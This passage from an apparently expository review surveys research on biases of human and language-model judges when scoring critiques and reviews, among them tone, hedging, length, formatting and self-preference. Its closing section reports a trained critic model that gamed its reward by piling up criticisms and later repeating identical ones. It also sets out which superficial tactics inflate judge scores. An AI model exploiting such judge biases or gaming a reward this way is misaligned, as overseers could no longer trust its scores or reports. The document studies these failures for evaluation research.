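None of this shows whether raters notice valid points. In the most direct test, from 1998, Callaham and colleagues made up a medical manuscript with known flaws, collected reviews of it and asked editors to rate the reviews. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the ratings were somewhat correlated with the number of flaws each reviewer had reported. So the editors were responding to substance to some degree, but reviews that report more flaws are usually longer too, and length could have produced part of the correlation. The study could not separate the two because, unlike the NeurIPS trial, it had no padded copy of each review.

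Raters can credit a review for finding a flaw only if they recognize the flaw themselves. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which just one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted. If reviewers miss an inserted flaw that often, a rater who reads the paper quickly will rarely mark a review down for missing it.

Taechoyotin and Acuna (2025), in *REMOR*, a project to train a model to write peer reviews, concluded that "human preferences do not favor criticism". They used votes from an earlier project in which people compared pairs of reviews, some by humans and some by AI systems, and said which was better overall or called a tie. For each review, they measured the share of sentences that criticized, praised, gave an example, suggested an improvement and so on, and how far its wording overlapped with that of the paper. Then they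 fitted statistical models that give each feature a weight and predict that the review with the higher weighted total will win.

In the model the researchers chose, criticism had a weight of zero. But they had not allowed this model to use negative weights, so the zero could mean that voters were indifferent to criticism or that they disliked it. The other fits don't resolve this, because criticism has a negative weight in two of the six reported fits, a zero weight in two and a positive weight in two. The chosen model predicted the votes best, but it scored only 0.55 on F1, a measure of predictive accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The researchers tested it on 130 samples and acknowledge that the number of votes was small.

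The finding is therefore much weaker than its wording suggests. Praise also had a weight of zero in the chosen model, so it is hard to argue that the voters simply wanted to hear nice things. The measure counts critical sentences whether they are right or wrong, courteous or rude, so voters who liked valid criticism and disliked empty criticism could produce a weight near zero.

Suggestions did better, with a positive weight in five of the six fits. In the pneumonia example, this would favour a critic who adds "assign the drug at random" over one who only points out the difference between the clinics.

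Overlap in wording between the review and the paper was the strongest and most consistent predictor of a vote. This fits the NeurIPS trial, where some of the padding was copied from the paper's abstract. In both cases, raters may have taken repetition of the paper as evidence that the reviewer had understood it.

### What a judge could learn from these ratings

Taechoyotin and Acuna then used their weights in training, scaled to add up to nine. Overlap with the paper got 8.67, suggestions 0.16 and criticism 0.01. A model trained to maximize this score wrote reviews that the researchers found too long, redundant and hard to follow, which they blamed on the emphasis on overlap. They preferred the reviews of a second model, trained with equal weights for every feature. This was their own impression, without a blind comparison, and the grader was a formula, not a language model.

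None of these studies trained a language model judge on its ratings, so the effects on such judges can only be inferred. Human ratings don't show which of the raters' habits are mistakes, so a judge trained to predict the ratings could learn the mistakes too. If the ratings came from authors, it could learn to favor reviews that recommend acceptance. If they came from outside experts like those at NeurIPS, it could learn to reward length, a preference that researchers have also found in model judges. If the form asked how expert the critic seems, the judge might learn the association that Amabile found between negativity and intelligence. It might also learn that association without ratings, from the many reviews in its training text whose writers were trying to look clever.

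Collecting more ratings would solve only part of the problem. Goldberg and colleagues modelled each score as the sum of the review's quality, the rater's general leniency, and a remainder specific to that rater and review. Their estimates imply that quality accounts for only about a third of the variation in single scores. Averaging over many raters would shrink the other two parts. But quality in this model means whatever raters agree on, so if they all prefer longer reviews, that preference counts as quality too. A judge trained on the averages would learn that preference more reliably than one trained on single scores.

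It is harder to predict whether human ratings would push such a judge towards harsh critics or away from them, because that could depend on who the raters were and what they were asked. Onlookers may admire a negative critic, authors rate one lower, and experts with no stake in the paper seem largely indifferent to whether a review is positive or negative. None of the studies asked raters to choose the better critique between a polite and an insulting version of the same points.

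## How model judges respond to emotional and confident wording

No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether harsh wording earns a critique a higher score. Such a test would need critiques that vary tone and validity separately, like the four of the pneumonia plan. The existing evidence is indirect, because researchers have changed the wording of reviews, answers and papers and measured the effect on a model's scores, but the model was scoring something other than a critique. Judges gave lower scores to angry wording in several of these experiments and to hedged wording in others. A harsh critic could therefore lose points for anger and gain them for not hedging, so the overall effect of harshness is hard to predict.

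### Hostile reviews and a model editor

*Aspect-Guided Multi-Level Perturbation Analysis of Large Language Models in Automated Peer Review* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o as a senior conference reviewer, who reads the other reviews of a paper and recommends a decision. GPT-4o received a paper, its reviews and the authors' reply, and scored the paper from 1 to 10. The researchers used 508 papers accepted by the ICLR conference in 2024. They had GPT-4o rewrite the reviews in a negative and dismissive tone, then compared each paper's new score with its score under the original reviews.

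The hostile reviews raised the papers' scores by a small but statistically significant 0.08 to 0.18 points, depending on the prompt. The researchers conclude that a model can mistake an intensely negative review for a thorough one. But a model that made this mistake should give weight to the review's complaints and score the paper lower. The higher scores suggest, if anything, that GPT-4o discounted the reviews.

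Even that is doubtful, because almost every edit the researchers tried raised the score. The table shows the average change under three prompts. One asked for separate scores on several qualities, another for only an overall score, and the third for brief justifications.

| Edit | Separate scores | Overall score alone | Brief justifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile tone in the reviews | +0.08 | +0.17 | +0.18 |
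| Three false criticisms added to each review | +0.06 | +0.27 | +0.42 |
| Hostile tone in the authors' reply | +0.07 | +0.09 | +0.17 |
| Typos and muddled sentences in the paper | +0.06 | +0.32 | +0.47 |
| Favourable recommendations changed to "strong reject" | −0.01 | −1.65 | −0.58 |

Typos don't improve a paper, so something other than the intended change probably raised the scores. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o prefers its own writing. That would fit the table, since GPT-4o wrote every edit except the changed recommendations, which the researchers made by simple text replacement. To isolate the effect of tone, they would have needed reviews that GPT-4o had rewritten without making them hostile.

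Some evidence suggests that model judges favour machine-written criticism. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) compared feedback from teaching assistants with feedback from a language model. The model judge scored the teaching assistants' feedback lower than human raters did, and the language model's feedback higher. So when a model writes the harsh version of a human critique, any difference in the judge's scores may reflect the change of writer as well as the change of tone.

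The rewriting also changed what the reviews claimed. In the researchers' example, "The evaluation seems limited" became "The evaluation is fatally flawed", which removes a hedge and makes the flaw far more serious. GPT-4o reacted much more to verdicts than to tone. When it gave only an overall score, changing the verdict to "strong reject" lowered a paper's score by 1.65 points. If a harsh rewrite also added a recommendation to reject, the change in score would mostly come from the recommendation.

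### Emotional answers to questions

The best-known test of emotional wording is in *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write a good answer and a weaker one to each of 500 school-level and competition questions in mathematics and science. A judge model picked the better answer. GPT-4 Turbo then rewrote one of the two to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, and the judge chose again. The researchers tested six judges, all of them now old.

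They used two measures. Suppose that *y* is the judge's original choice for a pair of answers, *ŷ* is its choice after the rewrite, and *y*′ is its choice when it simply judges the original pair again. Over *N* pairs:

- Robustness rate = (number of pairs where *y* = *ŷ*) / *N*
- Consistency rate = (number of pairs where *y* = *y*′) / *N*

The consistency rate is how often a judge makes the same choice when nothing has changed. On these questions it was at least 0.97 for every judge, so random changes account for very few of the reversals. The table gives the robustness rates for cheerfulness and anger as percentages.

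| Judge | Better answer made cheerful | Better answer made angry | Weaker answer made angry |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 80% | 64% | 95% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68% | 37% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 24% | 99% |
| GLM-4 | 77% | 38% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 61% | 26% | 97% |
| Qwen2 72B | 73% | 28% | 93% |

A robustness rate counts changes of choice in either direction, so only the two anger columns together show that anger hurt an answer's chances. Judges often stopped choosing the better answer when it was rewritten in an angry tone, but they rarely switched to the weaker answer when that one was angry. GPT-4o changed its choice in 76% of pairs when the better answer was angry and in about 1% when the weaker answer was. Sadness and fear hurt about as much as anger, and cheerfulness hurt much less. GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weakest of the six models, was the least affected by anger, so choosing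 a more capable judge would not have solved the problem.

In one example from the experiment, the question was whether the word "laughter" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "lever" and "litter". Claude 3.5 Sonnet first preferred a formal answer to a chatty one. After GPT-4 Turbo rewrote the formal answer in an angry tone, ending it with "Get it right!", Claude chose the chatty answer. It still described the angry answer as "more direct and technically precise", but with a confrontational tone that might put some users off.

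That is a defensible reason if the judge is supposed to pick the answer that would serve a user better. Claude's other mistake is harder to defend. Both answers correctly said no, but the formal one claimed that "laughter" comes after "litter" in the alphabet, when it comes before "lever". Claude called this answer accurate both times, but reversed its verdict because the tone changed.

An angry rewrite can also be a worse explanation, and Ye and colleagues designed their method to work without human assessment, so some of the lost wins may reflect a real loss of quality. But lower quality seems unlikely to explain reversals in three-quarters of the pairs, especially since the rewriting model was told to preserve the meaning.

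In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), GPT-4o mini rewrote a chatbot's answers in an obnoxious and irritating tone without changing any factual claim. Model judges penalized these sarcastic answers heavily but were fairly lenient towards answers with major factual errors. *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) defines tone bias as the possibility that a positive or empathic answer will outscore a blunt one with the same facts.

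The older evidence suggests that judges do not reward hostility in answers to questions. They also seem to have penalized it too heavily, given how little some of them lowered scores for errors.

### A judge that barely reacted to negative tone

A larger and more recent study found almost no effect. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) altered answers to 4,500 questions in seven ways, each meant to leave the content unchanged. Judges scored every answer on its own from 1 to 10. One of the alterations changed the tone, with a positive and a negative version. The researchers made the "positive" version by adding a few objective, scholarly terms, so it was not cheerful.

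A language model rewrote the prose to change its tone, so a lower score could have meant that the rewriting had damaged the answer. To check for this, the researchers ran a human evaluation. They report that the rewrites preserved the quality of the answers as people rated it.

The researchers break down the results by type of edit for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A negative tone lowered the scores it gave by only 0.07 points on average, and by at most 0.11 on any of the nine sets of questions. The scholarly terms raised them by 0.02 to 0.34 points. Other superficial changes had far larger effects. For example, a note that most earlier reviewers had been dissatisfied with the answer lowered the answer's score by 1.56 points.

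This seems to contradict the findings of Ye and colleagues, but the two experiments differ in several ways that could explain it. When a judge has to choose between two answers, a small bias against one may decide the choice, while the same bias may be too small to change a whole-number score. The rewrites by Ye and colleagues were also theatrical, and a milder negative tone may have less effect. Finally, Llama 3.1 8B is a weak judge, and the weakest judge in the earlier experiment was also the least sensitive to anger. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

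Xu and colleagues also recorded the judge's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of a language model computes from the text it is processing. They recorded these at the end of the judge's input, for both the original and the edited answers. The activations for original answers formed a tight cluster, and those for most of the edited answers lay well outside it. Different kinds of edit moved the activations in different directions, and the separation became clearer in the later layers.

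To test whether these movements could cause unfair scores, the researchers took pairs of answers for which the edit had clearly changed the score, using a threshold of two points. They calculated the typical direction in which the activations had moved, *v*, and then changed the activations of a single layer while the judge was scoring an answer:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Here *h* is the layer's original activation, *h*′ is the altered one, and *α* sets the size and sign of the change. When the researchers added *v* for an unedited answer, the judge scored it as if it had the superficial defect. Subtracting *v* for an edited answer returned the score almost to normal. Random changes of the same size had less than about a tenth of the effect.

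These results are good evidence that the direction can control the score, though the researchers don't claim it is the only way bias arises. They are weaker evidence about tone, because the researchers tested three kinds of negative edit, and negative tone changed Llama's scores so little that few negative-tone pairs are likely to have passed the two-point threshold.

A simple classifier could distinguish original answers from negatively edited ones using only the activations, scoring about 0.97 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It could do this even when the edit had not changed the judge's score. Predicting which edits would lower the judge's score was harder. A simple predictor reached 0.82 on three sets of questions it had never seen, while a language model that read only the text reached about 0.63.

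An unchanged score therefore doesn't mean that the wording had no effect inside the judge. Models can also identify tone when asked. In the Werewolf study by Li and colleagues, a different team from the one that tested hostile reviews, a model's politeness labels matched the researchers' on 91% of the 43 rewrites that both researchers had labeled the same way. Whether tone affects a score seems to depend on how the judge uses that information.

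### Hedges and confident claims

Confidence is a more promising explanation for why a harsh critique might do well. Linguists use the term "epistemic markers" for phrases that show how sure a writer is, such as "certainly" or "perhaps". *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced a benchmark called EMBER to test whether judges still reach the right verdict when answers contain these markers. Most of the judges it tested were biased against the markers, more strongly against those expressing uncertainty. Those judges are now two years old, but newer ones have a similar weakness.

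Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, tested how confident wording affects model reviews of whole research papers. They took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, half of which the conference had accepted, and had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a hesitant version of each. They instructed it to keep the evidence and the scope of every claim the same. The original papers had 1.5 hedges per thousand words, the confident versions 0.8 and the hesitant versions 13.6. Six models then reviewed each version separately and scored it from 1 to 10.

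| Judge | Confident version scored higher | Hesitant version scored higher | Average score, confident | Average score, hesitant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Gemma 3 | 52% | 9% | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 6.1 | 5.3 |

The two versions tied in the remaining cases. All six judges favoured the confident version, although GPT-5.5 gave both versions the same score in 72% of cases and Gemini's preference was slight. The average differences are modest, and no larger than the variation between a judge's repeated reviews of the same text, but they can matter near a cut-off. With an acceptance threshold of 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the confident version but not the hesitant one for 21% of the papers, and did the reverse for 2.8%.

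The experiment includes a kind of comparison that the test of hostile reviews lacked. Claude Opus 5 also rewrote the same papers to sound more like native or non-native English speakers had written them, and the judges showed no consistent preference between those versions. So the preference for confident papers is unlikely to come merely from having a model rewrite them.

The effect seems to come mostly from judges penalizing hedging rather than rewarding boasting. All six judges scored the hesitant versions lower than the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma 3 scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. In a follow-up with three of the judges, adding hedges to the confident versions lowered the scores all three gave. Removing emphatic words such as "clearly" had a smaller effect, which was significant only for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding such words to a hesitant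 paper did not reliably raise its score.

Some of the penalty may be fair. The researchers illustrate their method on a passage from their own introduction. In the original, their framework changes a paper's style "while preserving its underlying research content". In the hesitant version, it does so "while seeking to preserve" that content, which a reader could reasonably take to mean that the attempt may have failed. The hesitant papers also scored lower on the researchers' automatic check of factual consistency (0.895, against 0.965 for the confident ones, where 1 is best), and removing the hedges and emphatic words closed about half of the gap.

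Still, a judge with the full paper can check the evidence instead of guessing its strength from the verbs. The extra hedges affected the judges' view of the research as well as the writing. Their written reviews described the methods, theory and contribution of the confident versions more favourably, although the research was the same.

A judge can agree closely with human reviewers and still favor confident wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the most lopsided preference for confidence, scoring the confident version higher seven times as often as the hesitant one. Its scores also agreed best with those of human reviewers, and on the researchers' measure it agreed with the reviewers better than they agreed with one another (0.882 against 0.835). It would therefore have ranked first of the six judges in a check that only compared their scores with human scores.

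Not every change of rhetoric has this effect. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) also tested rewrites that kept a paper's content. On average they changed its score by only 0.003 points under ordinary instructions and 0.020 under strict ones. The average hides differences among the judges, since Claude Sonnet 5 scored the rewritten papers lower under both sets of instructions. But the result is compatible with the one from Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in which more confident wording seldom improved much on the original. Persuasive polish may do little for an ordinary paper, while a large dose of hedging does clear harm. (The tone of a judge's own instructions is a separate influence, and *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) suggests that it mainly changes how strict the judge is.)

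A judge might have good reason to distrust hedges if hedged answers were usually wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that language models' hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time, compared with 40.2% for unhedged ones. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, so a hedge roughly doubles the odds that an answer is wrong. The absence of a hedge lowers those odds by only about 15%, and three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge.

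A judge that cannot check an answer could therefore treat hedging as a weak sign that the answer is wrong, but it should treat a confident tone as almost no evidence that the answer is right. Both clues are of little use when the judge can check the answer itself. The figures for language models don't apply to human critics, who hedge out of politeness as well as doubt.

There seems to be no figure for how often current judges prefer a confident wrong answer to a hedged correct one. The experiment on research papers can't provide one, because both versions of each paper describe the same research, but it does give a rough sense of the size of the effect. Hedging lowered the papers' scores by an average of 0.1 to 0.8 points, depending on the judge. If a judge deducted less than that for a flaw, it would score flawed but confident work above sound but hesitant work.

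Some judges do take off less. When the team that tested hostile reviews removed important details of the method from papers, GPT-4o lowered its scores by an average of only 0.07 points. It lowered them by 0.04 for exaggerated claims of novelty. Those figures come from an older judge and different papers, so the comparison makes the reversal plausible but doesn't prove it.

### Why critiques may be different

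The results on anger may not transfer to critiques, because a negative attitude is out of place in an answer to a dictionary question but normal in a review. Reviewers often write that an analysis fails or that a conclusion is unsupported, so a model judge may treat harsher wording as more of the same, or even as a sign of rigour. The experiments on answers can't distinguish these possibilities, because being harsh to someone who asks a question doesn't suggest rigour.

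The anger is also directed at different people. The angry answer about the dictionary scolded the user, and Claude marked it down because users might find it off-putting. A critic who calls the pneumonia plan "sloppy" and "amateurish" insults the team that wrote it. A judge working for an editor who wants to know whether the plan is sound may not consider the team's feelings when scoring the criticism. It will if its instructions ask for politeness, as Fichtl and colleagues' instructions did.

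Critiques are also harder to check than maths answers. Ye and colleagues found that the superficial changes they tested had larger effects on everyday requests than on maths and science questions, though the comparison is rough because they tested different changes on the two sets. They suggest that the two answers to an everyday request are often close in quality, which leaves more room for other influences. A judge that compares two critiques of a long study plan without checking them against the plan could be in a similar position. Tone could then matter more than it did for the maths answers, whether it helps or hurts a critique.

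The penalty for hedging seems more likely to carry over to critiques, since hedges look much the same there as in papers, and it would lower the scores of critics who hedge to be polite. The apologetic version of the point about the clinics has at least two hedges ("perhaps" and "seem") in 26 words, more than five times the density in the hesitant research papers. A full review would probably have a lower density of hedges, but it would still describe the flaw in hesitant language. Politeness without hedges should be safer. The polite critics in the original four-way comparison only thank the team for a thoughtful plan, and a penalty for hedging would not apply to that.

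This evidence suggests that a critic is most likely to get an undeserved high score by sounding confident without being insulting. Such a critic would leave out "sloppy" and "amateurish" and calmly make the false complaint about the definition of recovery, avoiding both the anger and the hedging that the judge would penalize.

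## How length and the number of complaints affect scores

A critic can also raise a score by writing more, without changing tone. Length and tone are hard to separate, and a longer review can be either politer or harsher. The apologetic version of the point about the clinics is 11 words longer than the bald version, so a judge that rewards length would favor the polite critic. But a hostile critic who finds fault with everything also writes a long review, and a judge that rewards the number of complaints would favor the hostile critic.

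A critique may be longer because it uses more words for the same points, makes more valid points, or just makes more points, valid or not. Suppose a critic of the pneumonia plan complains only that the treated patients come from a clinic with milder cases, but the plan has a second real flaw because the doctors who record the temperatures know who received the drug. The table shows how three imaginary judges would change the critique's score if the critic added a sentence.

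| Added sentence | Judge that rewards length | Judge that counts complaints | Judge that checks complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In other words, the patients who get the drug are less ill to begin with." (a repeat) | Higher | Same, unless it counts the repeat | Same |
| "The doctors who record the temperatures know who received the drug." (new and true) | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| "The plan has no definition of recovery." (new and false) | Higher | Higher | Lower |

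All three judges give higher scores to critiques with the true addition, so the fact that longer critiques score higher isn't by itself evidence of a fault. To identify a fault, researchers have to know what the extra words contain.

### Why the 2026 measurements disagree

In 2023 and 2024 several teams reported that model judges favoured long answers, a tendency known as verbosity bias. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) cites Saito and colleagues and Wu and Aji among them.

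The results from 2026 seem to conflict. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers on MT-Bench, a collection of chatbot answers that experts have compared in pairs. For every judge, the correlation between the two answers' difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011, where 0 means no relationship. They conclude that verbosity bias is now small, at least under the single rubric they used.

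Soumik had five judges compare 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should have called every pair a tie. His bias score is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to 1. Three judges clearly preferred the longer answers.

All five of his judges were among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested, so we can compare the two results.

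| Judge | Correlation between length and verdict (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the lengthened answer (Soumik) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 |

The two columns are on different scales, but the contrast for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro is too large for that to matter. The explanation is that the studies measured different things. Norman and colleagues used answers as the chatbots had written them, in which length and content vary together. Their result means that knowing which answer is longer says almost nothing about which one the judge will choose. It doesn't say what would happen if someone padded one of the answers. A judge could reward padding and still show no correlation if the longer answers in the collection happened to be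 slightly worse in other ways. And a perfectly fair judge would show a positive correlation if the longer answers were better. (The differences between the 21 judges mean nothing either. MT-Bench has 2,391 comparisons, and chance alone often produces correlations of about 0.02 in a sample of that size.)

Soumik's test measures the effect of padding more directly, but it is small. Claude's score of −0.12 is a net difference of six pairs out of 50, which could easily be luck, so the evidence that Claude prefers short answers is weak. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are net differences of 22 and 20 pairs, which luck would not explain. Their preference for longer answers might be partly fair if those answers explained things better. Soumik also included 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one. All five judges chose the complete answer in at least 88%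 of these pairs, so none of them was choosing by length alone.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, took a third approach and added the same generic, harmless text to answers from LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to tempt judges into choosing the worse answer. Their measure of verbosity bias fell from 0.547 for the smallest judge, Qwen3 1.7B, to about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. It isn't surprising that padding could sway the smallest judge, since it chose the better answer in only 46% of the original pairs, which is no better than chance. The MiniMax result matters more because the padding still affected MiniMax M2.7, which had the lowest correlation (0.0004) in the audit by Norman and colleagues.

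A fixed string unrelated to the question is also about the easiest kind of padding to spot. The padding that impressed human raters at NeurIPS would be a harder test for a model, because it repeated the review's contents and the paper's abstract.

The results are therefore compatible. Length seems to have little effect on how current judges choose between ordinary answers, but several of them still favour deliberately lengthened ones. For critiques, the second finding matters more when the critic gains from a high score, because the critic then has a reason to pad.

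Layout may matter more than length. Soumik also gave the judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one formatted in markdown, which adds headings and bullet points. Four of the five judges strongly preferred the formatted version, with bias scores from 0.40 to 0.76, while GPT-4o's was 0.10. Two people who compared 30 of the pairs preferred the formatted version 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for those four judges. A critic might therefore get a better score by splitting one objection into five bullet points, although the experiment used answers, not critiques.

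### Longer critiques of answers about images

In MM-CRITIC, the test of how well models criticize answers to questions about images, models that wrote longer critiques tended to score higher. Zeng and colleagues compared the average critique length of 18 critic models with their average scores from GPT-4.1. Every model that averaged more than 8 out of 10 wrote long critiques. GPT-4.1 was given a reference critique each time, so providing the judge with a reference doesn't remove the association.

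Two versions of Qwen2.5-VL, one with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and one with 72 billion, were almost equally good at judging whether an answer was correct, at 82.9% and 83.4%. But GPT-4.1 gave the smaller model's critiques an average score of 8.2 and the larger model's 6.9. Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to the smaller model's longer critiques.

The model o4-mini was best at telling right answers from wrong ones but came fourth on GPT-4.1's scores. A critique can be right that an answer is wrong and still explain the error badly, so the two measures don't have to agree. Zeng and colleagues point out that longer critiques often contain fuller step-by-step reasoning. Nobody padded or shortened the critiques while keeping their points the same, so the longer ones may have partly or wholly deserved their higher scores.

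Zeng and colleagues checked whether the results depended on using GPT models to judge the critics and write the references. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write new reference critiques for a smaller set, and had both GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 judge five of the critics. The rankings stayed the same except that Claude swapped two models with similar scores. This makes bias towards GPT's style a less likely explanation, but both judges could still be biased towards longer critiques.

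### Photographs, where the winner depends on the judge

In *MM-CRITIC*, the length of a critique was up to the model. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?*, Ghiasvand, Amirizaniani and colleagues (2026) controlled it through the prompt. They collected 1,227 posts from a Reddit forum where photographers ask strangers for criticism, with three human critiques of each photograph, and had nine models critique the same photographs. The human critiques averaged 54 words. When the prompt asked for 50 to 150 words, the models' average lengths ranged from 101 to 151 words.

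For 100 of the posts, four judges compared a human critique with a model's and chose the one that would be more useful to the photographer. The judges saw the photograph and the post but not who had written which critique. They did this for six of the models, then again with critiques the models wrote under a limit of 30 to 60 words. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model's critique, averaged over the six models.

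| Judge | Limit of 50–150 words | Limit of 30–60 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 42% |

Ghiasvand and colleagues put the fall at 6 to 19 percentage points, depending on the judge, a slightly wider range than these averages give. However, Gemini's preference for the critiques by the two smallest models rose by four points when those critiques became shorter, though from a very low level.

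The shorter critiques also made fewer points. Ghiasvand and colleagues used keywords to record which of seven topics each critique mentioned. When the limit tightened, the share of the model Gemma 4's critiques that mentioned lighting fell from 76% to 57%, and the share that mentioned mood fell from 67% to 41%. The scores may have fallen because the critiques had fewer words, fewer points, or both.

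Even the models' short critiques covered far more topics than the human ones. People mentioned composition in 48% of their critiques, lighting in 23% and mood in 11%. With the looser limit, every model mentioned composition at least 97% of the time and lighting and mood at least 61% of the time. The real gaps are somewhat smaller, because the keyword search was more likely to miss a topic in the human critiques, which are less technical. People tend to choose the two or three things that would most improve the photograph, while models comment on most of the standard topics.

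Many of the points on such a list would fit almost any picture. When the models received only a post's title and description, their critiques were nearly as close in topic to the human critiques as when they could also see the photograph. Similarity scores were around 0.6, and seeing the photograph raised them by only 0.03 on average, though by more for the strongest models. The measure is coarse, but the result suggests that a critic can produce much of a broad critique without examining the work.

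The judges disagreed most about the weakest critics. For the two smallest models, GPT-4o preferred the model's critique to the human one in 73% and 81% of comparisons, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5 did so in only 9% to 12%. Someone who used only GPT-4o would conclude that a small model criticizes photographs better than people do, and someone who used only Claude would conclude the opposite. The judges appear to have read the critiques similarly, even though they disagreed about which was better. When Ghiasvand and colleagues asked them to rate how similar the two critiques in each pair were in substance, any two judges were within a point of each other on a five-point scale in 98% of cases.

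The study doesn't show which judge was right, because nobody asked people which critique was more useful. But length can't fully explain the preference for model critiques. All four judges still preferred critiques from the two strongest models, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5, in a majority of comparisons when those models had to write 30 to 60 words.

Replacing the judge with a formula doesn't solve the problem. One common formula, ROUGE-L, measures how much wording a critique shares with human critiques of the same photograph, and it favours short texts. With no word limit, Gemma wrote 381 words on average and scored 0.101. With the tightest limits, it wrote fewer than 50 words and scored 0.163. Human critiques scored only 0.147 when compared with one another, so by this measure Gemma's short critiques were more similar to human critiques than human critiques were to each other.

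### Feedback to students

*Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* shows how hard it is to separate the effects of length and authorship. Nine teaching assistants and OpenAI's o1 model wrote feedback on students' explanations of short programs. Three people rated the feedback without knowing who had written it, and o1 rated it too. The model overrated its own feedback and underrated the assistants'.

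o1's feedback was also longer, averaging 61 words to the assistants' 35, so a judge that rewarded length would have seemed to favour its own work. The researchers did not test how length affected o1's ratings, but two of their comparisons count against that explanation. The human raters rated an assistant who averaged 65 words much higher than one who averaged 22, while o1 rated the two about equally. The human raters also rated an assistant who averaged 37 words higher than the one who averaged 22, while o1 rated the shorter feedback higher. These comparisons involve only 30 pieces of feedback from each assistant, but they suggest that o1 favoured its own feedback for something other than length, perhaps its familiar wording.

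The human raters tended to give higher ratings to assistants who wrote more (a correlation of 0.50), but with only ten writers, including o1, this could be due to chance. The assistant who wrote the most, at 83 words, was rated below o1 and below four assistants who wrote less than half as much. That assistant's messages often gave away the answer, which the rubric penalized. The raters had specific things to check and noticed this fault despite the extra words.

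### What happens when the score becomes a reward

A judge's preference for long critiques does limited damage when researchers only compare critics, but it can do much more in training, because the critic changes in response. Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for critiques that matched a human's, and their experiments went wrong in two ways.

They first rewarded recall, the share of the human's points that the model's critique covers. This was a reasonable choice, since in their test on 49 hand-labelled critiques, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 46 of the labels using recall over all the human's points, the best result of any method they tried. But nobody had written those critiques to score well on recall. Once recall became the reward, the model piled up criticisms because wrong ones didn't lower its score.

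Wang and colleagues then switched to F1, which also falls when a critique makes points that the human did not. If the human makes *h* points, the model makes *c*, and *m* of them match one to one, then:

- Recall = *m* / *h*
- F1 = 2*m* / (*h* + *c*)

They also told the grader, GPT-5 mini, to compare only the core arguments and leave out trivial complaints. A critique earned a bonus if its F1 was above 0.5. The full reward for each attempt was:

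- −1 if the output was in the wrong format
- 0 if the model chose the wrong answer
- 1 if it chose the right answer but the critique did not earn the bonus
- 1 + *λ* if it chose the right answer and the critique earned the bonus, where *λ* is a number between 0 and 1

A critique could therefore never make up for a wrong choice. When Wang and colleagues removed that condition, the trained model did worse on five of seven benchmarks.

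An invented example shows what F1 fixes and what it leaves open. Suppose the human's critique has two core points.

| The model's critique | Recall | F1 | Bonus? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two points, one of which matches | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Ten points, two of which match | 1.00 | 0.33 | No |
| Five points, two of which match | 1.00 | 0.57 | Yes |
| One matching point made twice and one that doesn't match, with the repeat counted as another match | 0.50 | 0.57 | Yes |

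The critique with ten points scores highest on recall and lowest on F1, so switching from recall to F1 removes the reward for making many complaints. A critic that covers both of the human's points can still make as many as three others without losing the bonus.

The last row shows a different weakness. If the grader counts a repeated point as another match, repetition makes a larger share of the critique look correct, even though it covers no more of the human's points. Something like this may have happened with Wang and colleagues' model, though they don't explain exactly how it gained from repetition. After long training with F1, the model began to repeat identical criticisms. Its outputs became extremely long and its reward for critiques rose implausibly high, while its reward for choosing the right answer fell. That fall revealed the problem, because a model that was getting better at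 criticism should not have been getting worse at telling which answer was better.

To address this, they changed the grader's instructions. Before comparing the two critiques, the grader now checks whether the model has made the same argument several times. Their account of the problem includes no figures for how well this change works on its own.

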